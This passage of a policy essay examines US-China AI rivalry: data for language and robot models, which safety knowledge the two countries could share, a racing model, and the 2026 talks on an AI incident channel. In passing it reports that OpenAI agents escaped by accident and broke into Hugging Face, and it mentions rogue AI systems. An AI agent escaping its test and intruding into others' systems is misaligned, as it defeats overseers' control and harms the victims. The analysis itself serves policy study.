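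American companies also own much of the software used for office work. Google does not need to build a copy of Google Docs, and it can see how hundreds of millions of people use the real one. Kourabi and Patel think that internal politics, more than any technical problem, has slowed Google's use of this advantage for training. Other AI companies form partnerships. Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI works with the shopping and payments companies Shopify and Stripe.

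Lambert notes that Chinese businesses have historically bought very little software of this kind. China therefore probably has fewer detailed records of office work, and fewer software companies that could supply them, than one would expect from its population. Tencent and ByteDance have launched AI tools for the workplace, which could narrow the difference if enough companies adopt them.

Beijing could try to make up the shortfall by decree. It treats data as a strategic national resource and has far more power than Washington to order hospitals, banks and power companies to hand over their records. NSDPI's *China’s AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), a study from a security institute at the University of Virginia, finds that organisations hinder this policy by keeping their data to themselves, and local governments by protecting their own interests. A co-founder of Z.ai complained in People's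 Daily that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered", as Dagher reports. His company would benefit if the state collected the data for it, but his complaint fits what Lambert heard.

A government that overcame these obstacles would still have only raw data. A million hospital records show what doctors did but not whether another treatment would have worked better, and a model can't try other treatments on past patients. Somebody would have to turn the records into tasks with reliable scores, which is the work China's data industry does least well.

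Beijing thinks some of its companies' data is worth protecting. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting the transfer of important training data abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna, 2026). That doesn't necessarily mean the data is better than America's, because a government can want to keep useful data at home even when its rival has more of it.

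### Do more users make a better model?

China's lead in the use of open-weight models could still matter if users improve those models. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on the security risks of economic ties with China, makes this case in *Two Loops* (2026). It argues that cheap, open models attract users around the world, their use helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users. Developers had already made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models when the paper came out.

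For this to work, the developer has to learn what the users did. A company that runs its model as an online service can see every request, subject to its privacy terms. A company that publishes its model's weights gains users but gives up most of their data. When a hospital downloads Qwen and runs it on its own computers, Alibaba doesn't see how it is used. Many people who use Chinese models through OpenRouter send their requests to another company that hosts the model. Alibaba still gets bug reports, published research and other people's variants, and Chinese developers told Lambert that they value this feedback, but it is much less detailed than a record of every success and failure.

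Programmers also tend to give AI companies clearer feedback than other users do. They accept or reject an AI agent's changes, and their tests pass or fail, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe rarely reports how the dish turned out. Lambert found that most of the Chinese AI developers he met were devoted to Claude for their own programming, even though it is nominally banned in China. Some of the country's most informative feedback may therefore be going to Anthropic, where users' settings allow it.

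Additional users also help less and less. If a company asks people which of two answers they prefer, 10,000 votes give a margin of error of about one percentage point. A million votes reduce it to about a tenth of a point, so a hundred times as many votes give only ten times the precision. A very large user base is more valuable for finding rare problems. If one session in a million involves a particular fault in a bank's software, a company with few users may never see it.

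The best evidence that user data helps in training comes from two American coding companies, Cursor and Windsurf. Kourabi and Patel write that both could train competitive models on data from their users, despite having far fewer resources than the leading AI companies. Both had far fewer users than ChatGPT, but their data came from programmers doing real work and was easy to score. They also needed compute. Cursor used more of it on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing company's blog.

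Chinese models came to handle most of the traffic among OpenRouter's top ten during 2026, yet they were further behind American models in November than in July. This isn't a clean test of whether having more users decides who leads, because the Chinese companies didn't see much of that traffic and American companies had more chips throughout. But it suggests that any benefit from so many users was too small to make up for those disadvantages.

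When a model is open, the benefit of user data can even go to another country. The American company Cursor built its Composer 2 partly on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and could improve it with data from its own customers. Moonshot would not get that data unless Cursor chose to share it.

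## Does China's robot programme give it data that others lack?

Robots have no equivalent of the decades of online code from which AI models can learn to write software. To pick up an egg, a robot needs data on how hard to grip, what a slipping shell feels like and how far to turn its wrist, but hardly anyone recorded such things until companies wanted them for robots. People and machines therefore have to produce this data one movement at a time.

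The case for a Chinese data advantage is strongest in embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through robots or vehicles. China can build robots cheaply and hire people to operate them, and its local governments help pay for the buildings.

The amount needed may be enormous. In August 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a report on robot data with a Shanghai humanoid robot company. It cites an estimate that a capable robot model would need 1.1 trillion tokens of data, if robot models follow the same rule as language models. A robot that acts eight times a second, with three tokens per action, and does two useful hours a day for 300 days would produce:

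8 × 3 × 3,600 × 2 × 300 ≈ 52 million tokens a year

At that rate the job would take about 21,200 robots a year, or nearly 13 million hours of work. CAICT puts the world's supply of good data at between a few hundred thousand and a million hours. Nobody knows whether robots follow the language-model rule, but robot companies also talk of needing tens of millions of hours.

### How people and robots make the data

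In the most direct method, a worker wearing a virtual reality headset guides a robot by remote control while sensors record its joint movements, grip and camera footage. The recordings fit the robot exactly because they come from its own body, but they are expensive. CAICT cites about 275 yuan ($41) per usable hour at a large centre and thousands of yuan at a small one.

Much of the cost is labour. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a centre in Wuhan where 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours of data a day. Each usable hour takes more than five hours of trainers' time, and other employees then label every few seconds of the video.

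Collecting data without a robot is cheaper. A worker can hold a gripper shaped like a robot's hand, or wear sensor gloves or a head camera while doing an ordinary job. But a camera doesn't record force, and software has to work out the path of the worker's hand and convert it into movements a robot arm could make.

A robot can also learn from its own successes and failures, as language models do in reinforcement learning. A language model can make many attempts at once on a few chips, whereas a robot's attempts take real time, may break things, and often require someone to put the objects back. CAICT considers records of robots working alone especially valuable because they include mistakes and recoveries, but few robots yet do enough real work to produce them.

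### Counting centres and robots

Interact Analysis, a market research firm, counted 64 collection centres open in China and 20 under construction. These widely quoted figures appear in Rai (2026), *China sends robots into the world to learn how to be human*, a Bloomberg article from August. The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* dates the 64 to the end of April and gives the firm's total, including planned centres, as at least 90. By the end of June, CAICT had counted more than 70 open and 46 planned or under construction.

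Beijing wants more robot data. Its plan for 2026-2030 names embodied AI as one of six future industries to develop. The plan's outline also covers training environments for robots, according to a Peking University professor quoted in People's Daily's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum*. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that in June the authorities told every province to choose at least 20 kinds of work and create places where robots could train on them.

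Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary, perhaps because sources define a humanoid differently, but they all put China far ahead. Xinhua says that China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world's total, while Bernstein, an investment research firm, puts Chinese shipments above 20,000. The Business Times gives a world total of about 19,100 for the first half of 2026, with more than 97% from China.

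Most of these robots aren't yet producing data from useful work. Bernstein estimated that data centres for robots bought about a fifth of the humanoids shipped in 2025. Zhu Kai, who manages a large centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district, said that fewer than 5% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical work on a production line, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*.

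China also has by far the most industrial robots. Its factories installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of the world's total, compared with almost 38,500 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The newsletter Six Degrees of Robotics' *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy* counts this as a data advantage. But *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German think tank on China, points out that most of these robots are fixed machines built for a single job. Data from a welding arm that repeats one movement is of little use for training a robot to tidy a kitchen.

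The centres' output is also uncertain. Zhu's centre, the largest in the country, has 100 robots and produces 29,000 hours of data a year. At that rate, 70 centres would produce about two million hours. CAICT expects the open centres to reach roughly ten million hours in 2026, about five times as much. Hand-held grippers could explain some of the difference. CAICT also warns that much of what the centres can record isn't ready for training.

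Chinese companies don't clearly have more data than American ones. A Goldman Sachs analyst told Bloomberg that the leading companies had about 500,000 hours of data each. Generalist AI, an American company, had already used more than that to train the model it released in April, according to CAICT. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported over 100,000 hours in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

### Why a new kitchen can beat another repetition

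Suppose 1,000 demonstrations at one table teach a robot to pour water. The robot may learn that the mug is always to the left of a red coaster, and fail when someone moves the mug. Another demonstration at the same table won't correct this, but one in a different kitchen might, because it shows the robot what can change while the task stays the same.

Researchers in Beijing and Shanghai tested this idea with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that they trained robots for four tasks, including pouring water and folding towels. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places after training on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 settings, with a different object in each setting. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

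As the researchers added settings and objects, the robots' scores improved roughly according to a power law:

1 − score = β × n^α

Here a perfect score is 1, n is the number of settings, each with its own object, and β and α are fitted to the results. Because α is negative, the gap to a perfect score shrinks as n grows, but more and more slowly. If α were −0.5, halving the gap would take four times as many settings. For placing a computer mouse on its mat, the researchers predicted that reaching a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 settings, 37 times as many as they had used.

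Repeating demonstrations with the same objects and settings helped much less. With 16 settings and 64 objects, performance barely improved between about 800 demonstrations and 6,400. The tasks were fairly easy, and the robot learned each one separately.

Later work on larger models mostly supports this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the advantage of variety over volume the most consistent finding, but notes that controlled studies are rare. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), adding new tasks and scenes along with more hours of video improved results faster than adding hours alone, especially in unfamiliar scenes.

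Variety doesn't always help, though. *MESA* (2026) found no consistent gain from adding demonstrations from 736 extra tasks without increasing the compute. The extra tasks used the same actions with different objects, so they may not have been different enough. The American model π0.5 did better with ten demonstrations per task than its predecessor did with 100, because its earlier training was better.

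More data still helps. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 44.1% with 30,000, and was still climbing. But that gain of 27 percentage points took 100 times as much data, and the robot still failed more than half the time. Precise work may be even harder to improve this way. In the three tasks studied in *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the data needed rose extremely steeply as the required precision increased. That matters for factories, where Chinese humanoids still struggle to fit small parts and cables.

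Many Chinese centres collect the wrong mixture of data for this. CAICT complains that they keep choosing tasks that are easy to record and show to visitors, such as folding clothes and tidying tables, and often use only a few kinds of table and object. China could correct this by collecting data in real workplaces and homes, as the June policy intends. The robot company X Square has started sending its machines to do chores in people's homes.

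### Recordings that fit only one robot

A robot may not be able to use what another robot has learned, because its arms are a different length, its fingers bend differently or its camera is in a different place. Companies also record data in different ways. CAICT cites a finding by Alibaba's Qwen team that in one public collection, 81% of the data from one type of robot arm failed a check of whether the commands matched the robot's movements.

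China's robot data is spread across many companies, which weakens the case for treating it as a single stock. The country has more than 140 humanoid makers, and CAICT says nearly every innovative company builds its own collection site and guards its methods. An industry standard for data quality was due to take effect on 1 November and could help, but it won't give competitors a reason to share.

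Better models are reducing the problem. *GE-Act 2.0* also tested a robot that had less than two hours of its own data for each of six groups of skills. When the total training data increased from 300 to 30,000 hours, the robot went from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding in five of the six groups. If this continues, China's scattered recordings will become more valuable, but so will recordings made elsewhere.

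### Video, simulation and collectors in other countries

American companies are getting around their shortage of robots by recording people. Rai reports that they use workers in India, Vietnam and other low-wage countries. One start-up, Human Archive, has signed up more than 120 Indian businesses whose workers wear cameras and sensor gloves, according to CAICT. Another, Sunday Robotics, has given gloves to over 2,000 people and recorded about ten million clips of housework in more than 500 homes. These homes probably provide more variety than identical mock kitchens.

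In *The Robotics Data Gap* (2026), Phillip An argues that phone video can't replace sensor data because it shows what a good fold looks like but not how firmly to hold the cloth. An runs a company that specialises in robot data, so he would benefit if developers agreed. The research partly contradicts him. *HumanScale* (2026) found that first-person video of people can be better than robot data for the first stage of training. That result is based on how well the model predicted movements, which doesn't always match how often a robot succeeds. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports the best results from a mixture of data from robots, hand-held grippers and first-person video.

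Simulation is another substitute. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without damage. The survey *Physical AI* describes a controller that was trained on many computer-generated bodies and then worked on two real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking, because the result depends on friction, softness and the exact point of contact. The United States has its own advantage in simulation, since the Chinese robot makers Unitree and Galbot both use simulation software from the American company Nvidia.

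Other countries are also building centres. Tutor Intelligence has put 100 robots in one building in Massachusetts, as many as Zhu has in Beijing. LG is converting part of its research campus in Seoul into a centre, and the Technical University of Munich is building a robot gym with the company NEURA. China has many more centres, but the method is not exclusive to China.

### Chinese and American models on the same tasks

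If China's data were already giving it better robots, Chinese models should do better in shared tests. *RoboChallenge* (2025) introduced a test in which different models control the same real robots. On 11 tasks with one type of arm, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a success rate of 33.6% for the model of that name, compared with 12.7% for π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. Alibaba has also entered a model, and its *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) compares it with models from Physical Intelligence and Nvidia on 30 tasks. Separately, CAICT says that a Tsinghua University model trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from homes beat π0.5 at folding clothes, clearing tables and closing zips.

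π0.5 is no longer hard to beat, but it isn't America's best model, as Physical Intelligence released a successor, π0.7, in April 2026. The developers of the newer models also reported these results themselves, so the tests don't establish which country now has the best robot model. MERICS judged that Chinese companies were still behind in general-purpose robot models and looked to American research for breakthroughs. A success rate of one in three is also far too low for a factory.

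### Would better robots give China better frontier AI?

CSET's *China's Embodied AI* reports that Western and Chinese scientists increasingly see AI with a body, real or simulated, as a promising successor to today's language models. The idea is that a system that acts in the world could learn things that text doesn't contain. If the scientists are right, China's robot data could eventually help it lead in frontier AI.

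So far, most of the benefit has gone from frontier AI to robotics. Many robot models are built on models that already understand language and images, so progress in frontier AI improves robots. American companies have reached the frontier in mathematics, programming and hacking with very few robots, and data from robots folding shirts would not have helped them find software flaws. A lead in robots would carry over to frontier AI only if robot data improved a model's general reasoning, and not only its handling of objects.

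A robot lead could matter sooner in manufacturing. Some Chinese humanoids already cost less than half as much as foreign ones, though Chinese companies still depend on German and Japanese precision parts and Nvidia's chips. MERICS cites a calculation that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's pay. Most Chinese models cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says they work only half as efficiently as people. A robot that did half as much work as a person in the same hours would be worth buying only at 80,000 yuan or less.

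If robots get past that point, China could make more goods with a shrinking workforce, including drones, ships and other weapons. This would add to the industrial strength that already worries American officials, whichever country has the best language model. MERICS notes that China has long supported unmanned military systems and that its robot companies may find it hard to avoid working with the armed forces. But a robot trained to clear tables has learned little about moving through rubble under attack, so the military would still have to collect much of its own data to use the robots in combat.

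## Which knowledge could be shared with China, and at what risk?

American companies could give China much of what it lacks in AI by handing over their training methods or their unreleased models. But governments can also share far less. For example, one government might warn the other that an AI system has escaped from a test, or explain how its experts check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A country would risk almost nothing by sending a warning, but it could lose its lead in AI by sharing a frontier model.

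| What a country shares | What the recipient gains | Does it speed up capabilities? | Can the sender take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Time to protect its own systems | Hardly, if the sender leaves out how it built the model | No, but each warning soon loses its value |
| Test methods | A better idea of what its models can do | Sometimes, because some methods draw more ability out of a model | No, but the sender can write new tests |
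| Verification tools | A way to check the other side's claims | Rarely | It can end inspections, but the design stays known |
| Safety techniques | Models that behave more reliably | Often, because reliable models are more useful | No |
| Capability research | A shorter route to stronger models | Yes | No, though it goes out of date |
| Model weights | A working model with all its abilities | Yes, at once | No |

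### From incident warnings to model weights

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for safety work that the United States and China could do together. They considered four dangers: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, reveal other national secrets, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden fault. They concluded that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and common procedures than on shared computing facilities or joint testing.

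This judgement is careful but untested. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists and so has a reason to want cooperation to look possible.

Warnings about incidents are the easiest knowledge to justify sharing. After Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, OpenAI took about a week to acknowledge that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing could have spent that week believing that the US government had attacked the bank. In a short message, Washington could have explained that the agents had escaped by accident, identified the computers they were using and described how to block them. None of this information would have helped a Chinese company train a better model.

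A warning can still reveal sensitive information, such as the existence of a powerful model that its developer had kept secret. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. For warnings to be useful, the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report and whom to tell. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could write such a standard together, because the work would mostly involve organizing existing knowledge. They add that today's public databases of AI incidents depend on news reports and so miss whatever companies don't disclose.

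Test methods are more sensitive. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's full ability, and these can also be used to improve models. For example, adding "think step by step" to a question greatly improved many models' answers, and developers later built this into their products. A test that measures a dangerous ability can also help someone who wants a model to have it, because they can check whether each new attempt is getting closer. A realistic test of attacks on the power grid may contain secrets about the grid.

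Many other tests carry little of this risk. American and Chinese experts could work together on detecting whether test questions were in a model's training data, or on tests for false and biased answers in several languages. They could also use the same general software for running tests, such as Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute already publishes.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. An inspector might confirm that a company trained a model on a particular dataset, which is narrower than finding out what data the company used. Governments have previously limited what inspectors can learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or insist on supplying its own.

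An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips could also learn how its owner protects it. A country that helped design a verification tool might hide a weakness in it and use that to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders who find faults. The bigger problem at present is that most of these tools are at an early stage, so rivals can reasonably research them together but can't yet rely on them to enforce an agreement.

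Techniques that make a model safer are often hard to separate from techniques that make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers value the method because it helps a model do what people want. Customers pay for the same thing, so a country that shared the method with a rival would also improve the rival's products.

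Some safety work carries a lower risk of leaks. Bucknall and colleagues think joint research on how to monitor AI agents from outside would avoid the main risks of testing the models themselves. They also suggest common standards for protecting weights from theft, written so that no company has to reveal its weights or its defences. American intelligence agencies might prefer Chinese companies to have weak security, but that would also make it easier for criminals to break in.

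Sharing capability research mainly helps the recipient build stronger models faster. American and Chinese scientists already share a lot of it, and they collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017 China has also been the largest foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety. Both countries have benefited. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. But frontier companies no longer publish most of what makes their best models good, and a leader that shared those details would give up its lead.

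Sharing a model's weights would give China the most capability, including any ability the model has to hack, and Chinese companies could remove the safeguards. A supervised test of the model would probably prevent any accident that sharing the weights would prevent.

### A rule for deciding

Whether to share something depends on two expected losses. Sharing is worthwhile if:

fall in accident risk × common loss > rise in the chance of losing the lead × loss from losing it

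The common loss is the harm that an accident anywhere would do to the country deciding whether to share knowledge. Only accidents that cross borders count, such as an engineered virus or an AI system that spreads through other countries' computers. Preventing a Chinese chatbot from giving Chinese customers bad advice does little for Americans.

In an example with invented numbers, sharing a safety technique would lower the chance of a catastrophic accident from 5% to 3%, and the accident would cause a loss of 100. Sharing would then reduce the expected loss from accidents by 0.02 × 100 = 2. But it would also raise the chance of losing the lead from 10% to 14%. If losing the lead would cause a loss of 30, sharing adds an expected loss of 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, and the country should share. If losing the lead would cause a loss of 60, sharing adds 2.4, and the country should not share.

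In this example the answer changes when the loss from losing the lead passes 50, so two people who agree completely about the technique could still disagree about sharing it. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to last a few months and mainly bring more hacking would choose a low number, while someone who expects it to end in a decisive strategic advantage might choose 100 or more.

The gain also depends on whether Chinese developers use the technique. If there were only an even chance that they would, the gain would fall from 2 to 1, and sharing would no longer be worthwhile even at the lower harm of 1.2. Chinese companies have published few results from safety tests, so outsiders can't easily see what they do with safety research. A government might therefore ask for evidence of use before sharing more.

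Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few percentage points, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the answer. The rule still helps in extreme cases. Sharing a warning about an incident hardly changes who leads, so even a small reduction in accident risk justifies it. Sharing frontier weights could remove the lead entirely, so it would have to prevent an enormous amount of harm to be justified. For safety techniques, the uncertainty is a reason to share general findings first and hold back the working details, because what has been shared can't be taken back.

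Bucknall and colleagues deliberately studied only the risks of cooperation. Their work therefore helps in judging the risks of sharing knowledge, but how much sharing would reduce the risk of accidents remains largely guesswork.

### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

Sharing can also change how much developers hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

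A team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. The team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than skimping on safety. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its safety level alone.

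Consider two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by lowering its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect a value of s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake if:

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without inviting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it is 1 point ahead, it can be completely safe.

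The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In most of these cases, teams that know more take greater risks. A team that sees a rival close behind gains a lot from cutting corners, while a team that can't tell whether it is ahead gains too little to justify the danger to itself. The exception is the last row, where enmity and the importance of skill are both low. There, teams that know only their own capability take the most risks, because a weak team has to assume that its rival is stronger.

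Another reason not to share capability research is that, in the model, helping the follower would narrow the gap, and a leader with a smaller lead chooses less safety. By contrast, sharing a technique that halved the speed a team lost by taking precautions would have the same effect as doubling µ. With high enmity and full information, either doubling µ from 2 to 4 or halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging their projects, but note that secrecy, which lowers risk in some cases, would make it harder to build trust.

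These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model is simpler than real competition. It has a single race with one winner, all teams dislike each other equally, and nobody learns from a small accident before causing a large one. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, and those that come second still have customers. The safest case also assumes that teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, but by 2026 anyone could look up most companies' test results within days of a release.

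The American companies that weakened their promises to pause, in some cases because they feared competitors, behaved much as the model predicts a team will when a rival is close behind.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. American cities would be safer if a Soviet officer couldn't start a war by himself. Bucknall and colleagues, citing a 2024 study of such transfers by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that the transfer was possible because both sides clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American weapons.

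RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier contact between experts can be critical to this kind of cooperation. RAND, an American think tank that does much of its work for the US government, wants Washington to help keep China's AI safe without making it more capable. It considers cooperation on incident reporting and risk management procedures less risky than technical cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues are less cautious and would also let rivals do technical research on verification together.

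An engineer could explain how a nuclear weapon's lock works without explaining how to build the weapon. Few AI safety techniques can be separated so cleanly from the model they protect, as the example of human feedback shows. Methods for securing model weights and reporting accidents come closest, so the nuclear precedent best supports sharing those.

Cooperation on civil nuclear power went much further, and people still disagree about whether it was wise. In 2024, two reactors designed by the American company Westinghouse were running at Haiyang, on China's east coast, while China built its own version of the design at the same plant. Yanliang Pan, writing for the American Foreign Service Association, argues that steady nuclear diplomacy benefited both countries and made the world safer. *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, an essay on former State Department official Christopher Ford's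 site, New Paradigms Forum, takes the opposite view. It argues that China built its nuclear industry in large part by systematically acquiring foreign technology, then expanded so fast that its regulators couldn't keep up.

Both accounts may be right. Learning to build a better reactor also teaches a country how to build reactors, and the United States gained a customer that later became a competitor. Full cooperation on AI models would probably have the same result sooner.

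The United States and China signed a general agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and renewed it about every five years until it lapsed in August 2024. That December they revived it for another five years but limited it to basic research, excluding critical and emerging technologies. They also added protections for researchers and rules on sharing data. The agreement covers only work between government agencies, so it doesn't stop a professor in California from writing a paper with one in Beijing.

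Basic research is hard to separate from applied research in AI. Deep residual networks began as a research idea, and companies could use them in products without first building a factory. It makes more sense to judge a result by what a recipient could do with it than by whether it counts as basic.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that didn't require either country to share knowledge with the other.

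After that, there were no official talks on AI until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi discussed AI there and agreed to start talks between their governments. These would be the first AI talks between the countries under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where they proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes two situations it could cover. One government might detect a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or one of its own autonomous systems might do something the other could mistake for an attack. In the second situation, the other side's automated defences might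 respond before any person had looked at what happened.

Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so in these documents "super intelligence" covers AI in general, not only systems much smarter than people.

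Five days after the summit began, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported. An incident channel doesn't require joint rules, so the two positions are compatible. But they suggest the White House would resist anything much more ambitious than that channel.

Bessent wanted to go somewhat further, and said on 10 November that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The risk depends on which practices they exchange. Officials could safely discuss how long to test a model and who should see the results, but methods for getting the most out of a model's hacking abilities are the sort of knowledge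 that Bucknall and colleagues consider especially sensitive.

A week after Bessent's speech, neither country had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These gaps could make the channel useless in an emergency. A developer may not know for days that its agents caused a break-in, and its government can't warn anyone until the developer tells it. Officials may also hesitate to admit an accident to a rival that could use the admission against them.

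Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua was more general, reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should cooperate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. If Bessent's is accurate, this promise is much wider than the one about nuclear weapons, and much harder to check, because neither army can see what software the other's drones are running.

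The Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen didn't settle the argument over chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant who was in the city for the summit, said farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that quick results on easier subjects could build some trust.

### How people in China see the offers

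Xi welcomed the talks but wanted broader cooperation. At the White House in September, he described healthy competition as a race without winners and losers in which each country tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He also asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies in the United States. Yadav reports in *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'* that Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. Taken literally, this position would leave little room for American export controls.

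China is asking for this while it is behind, as it was for most of its cooperation on fusion, so we can't infer from its requests what it would offer if it led.

Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious of Washington. According to Asia Times (2026), they attributed American interest in talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the advantage, and expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. State media had an obvious reason to present the talks as a sign of Chinese strength, and China was still behind on the best measurements. But they were right that talks wouldn't end the restrictions. Bessent confirmed in November that the United States would keep limiting sales of advanced chips.

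Academic opinion has been more favourable. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and credited the leaders with bringing it into a more practical framework. Qiu Zhenhai, founder of a Hong Kong research centre on globalisation, compared the safety talks to Cold War arms control. He thought fiercer competition made channels for managing risk more necessary, according to JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), an Indonesian report based on the South China Morning Post. The same report quotes Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, who called the dialogue a good start but didn't expect it to resolve the disputes over distillation, prices and the speed of development.

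The Chinese are least receptive to proposals to slow AI development. Tom's Hardware reports Chinese suspicion that American calls to slow down could be a way to hold back Chinese AI. A warning system avoids this objection because it leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

Beijing also prefers a larger forum. In November 2025 Xi promoted the body that became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, saying it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit a year later, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. Many poorer countries would gain more from Xi's version, since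 a private channel between Washington and Beijing gives them neither technology nor warnings. China would also gain influence.

### Scientists who meet without their governments

Scientists can discuss some of these subjects without waiting for officials. Western and Chinese researchers have issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and at a meeting in Venice they named verification as a possible area for cooperation. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, first published in interim form in May 2024. The report reviews existing research, so it can give governments a common set of facts without revealing any company's methods.

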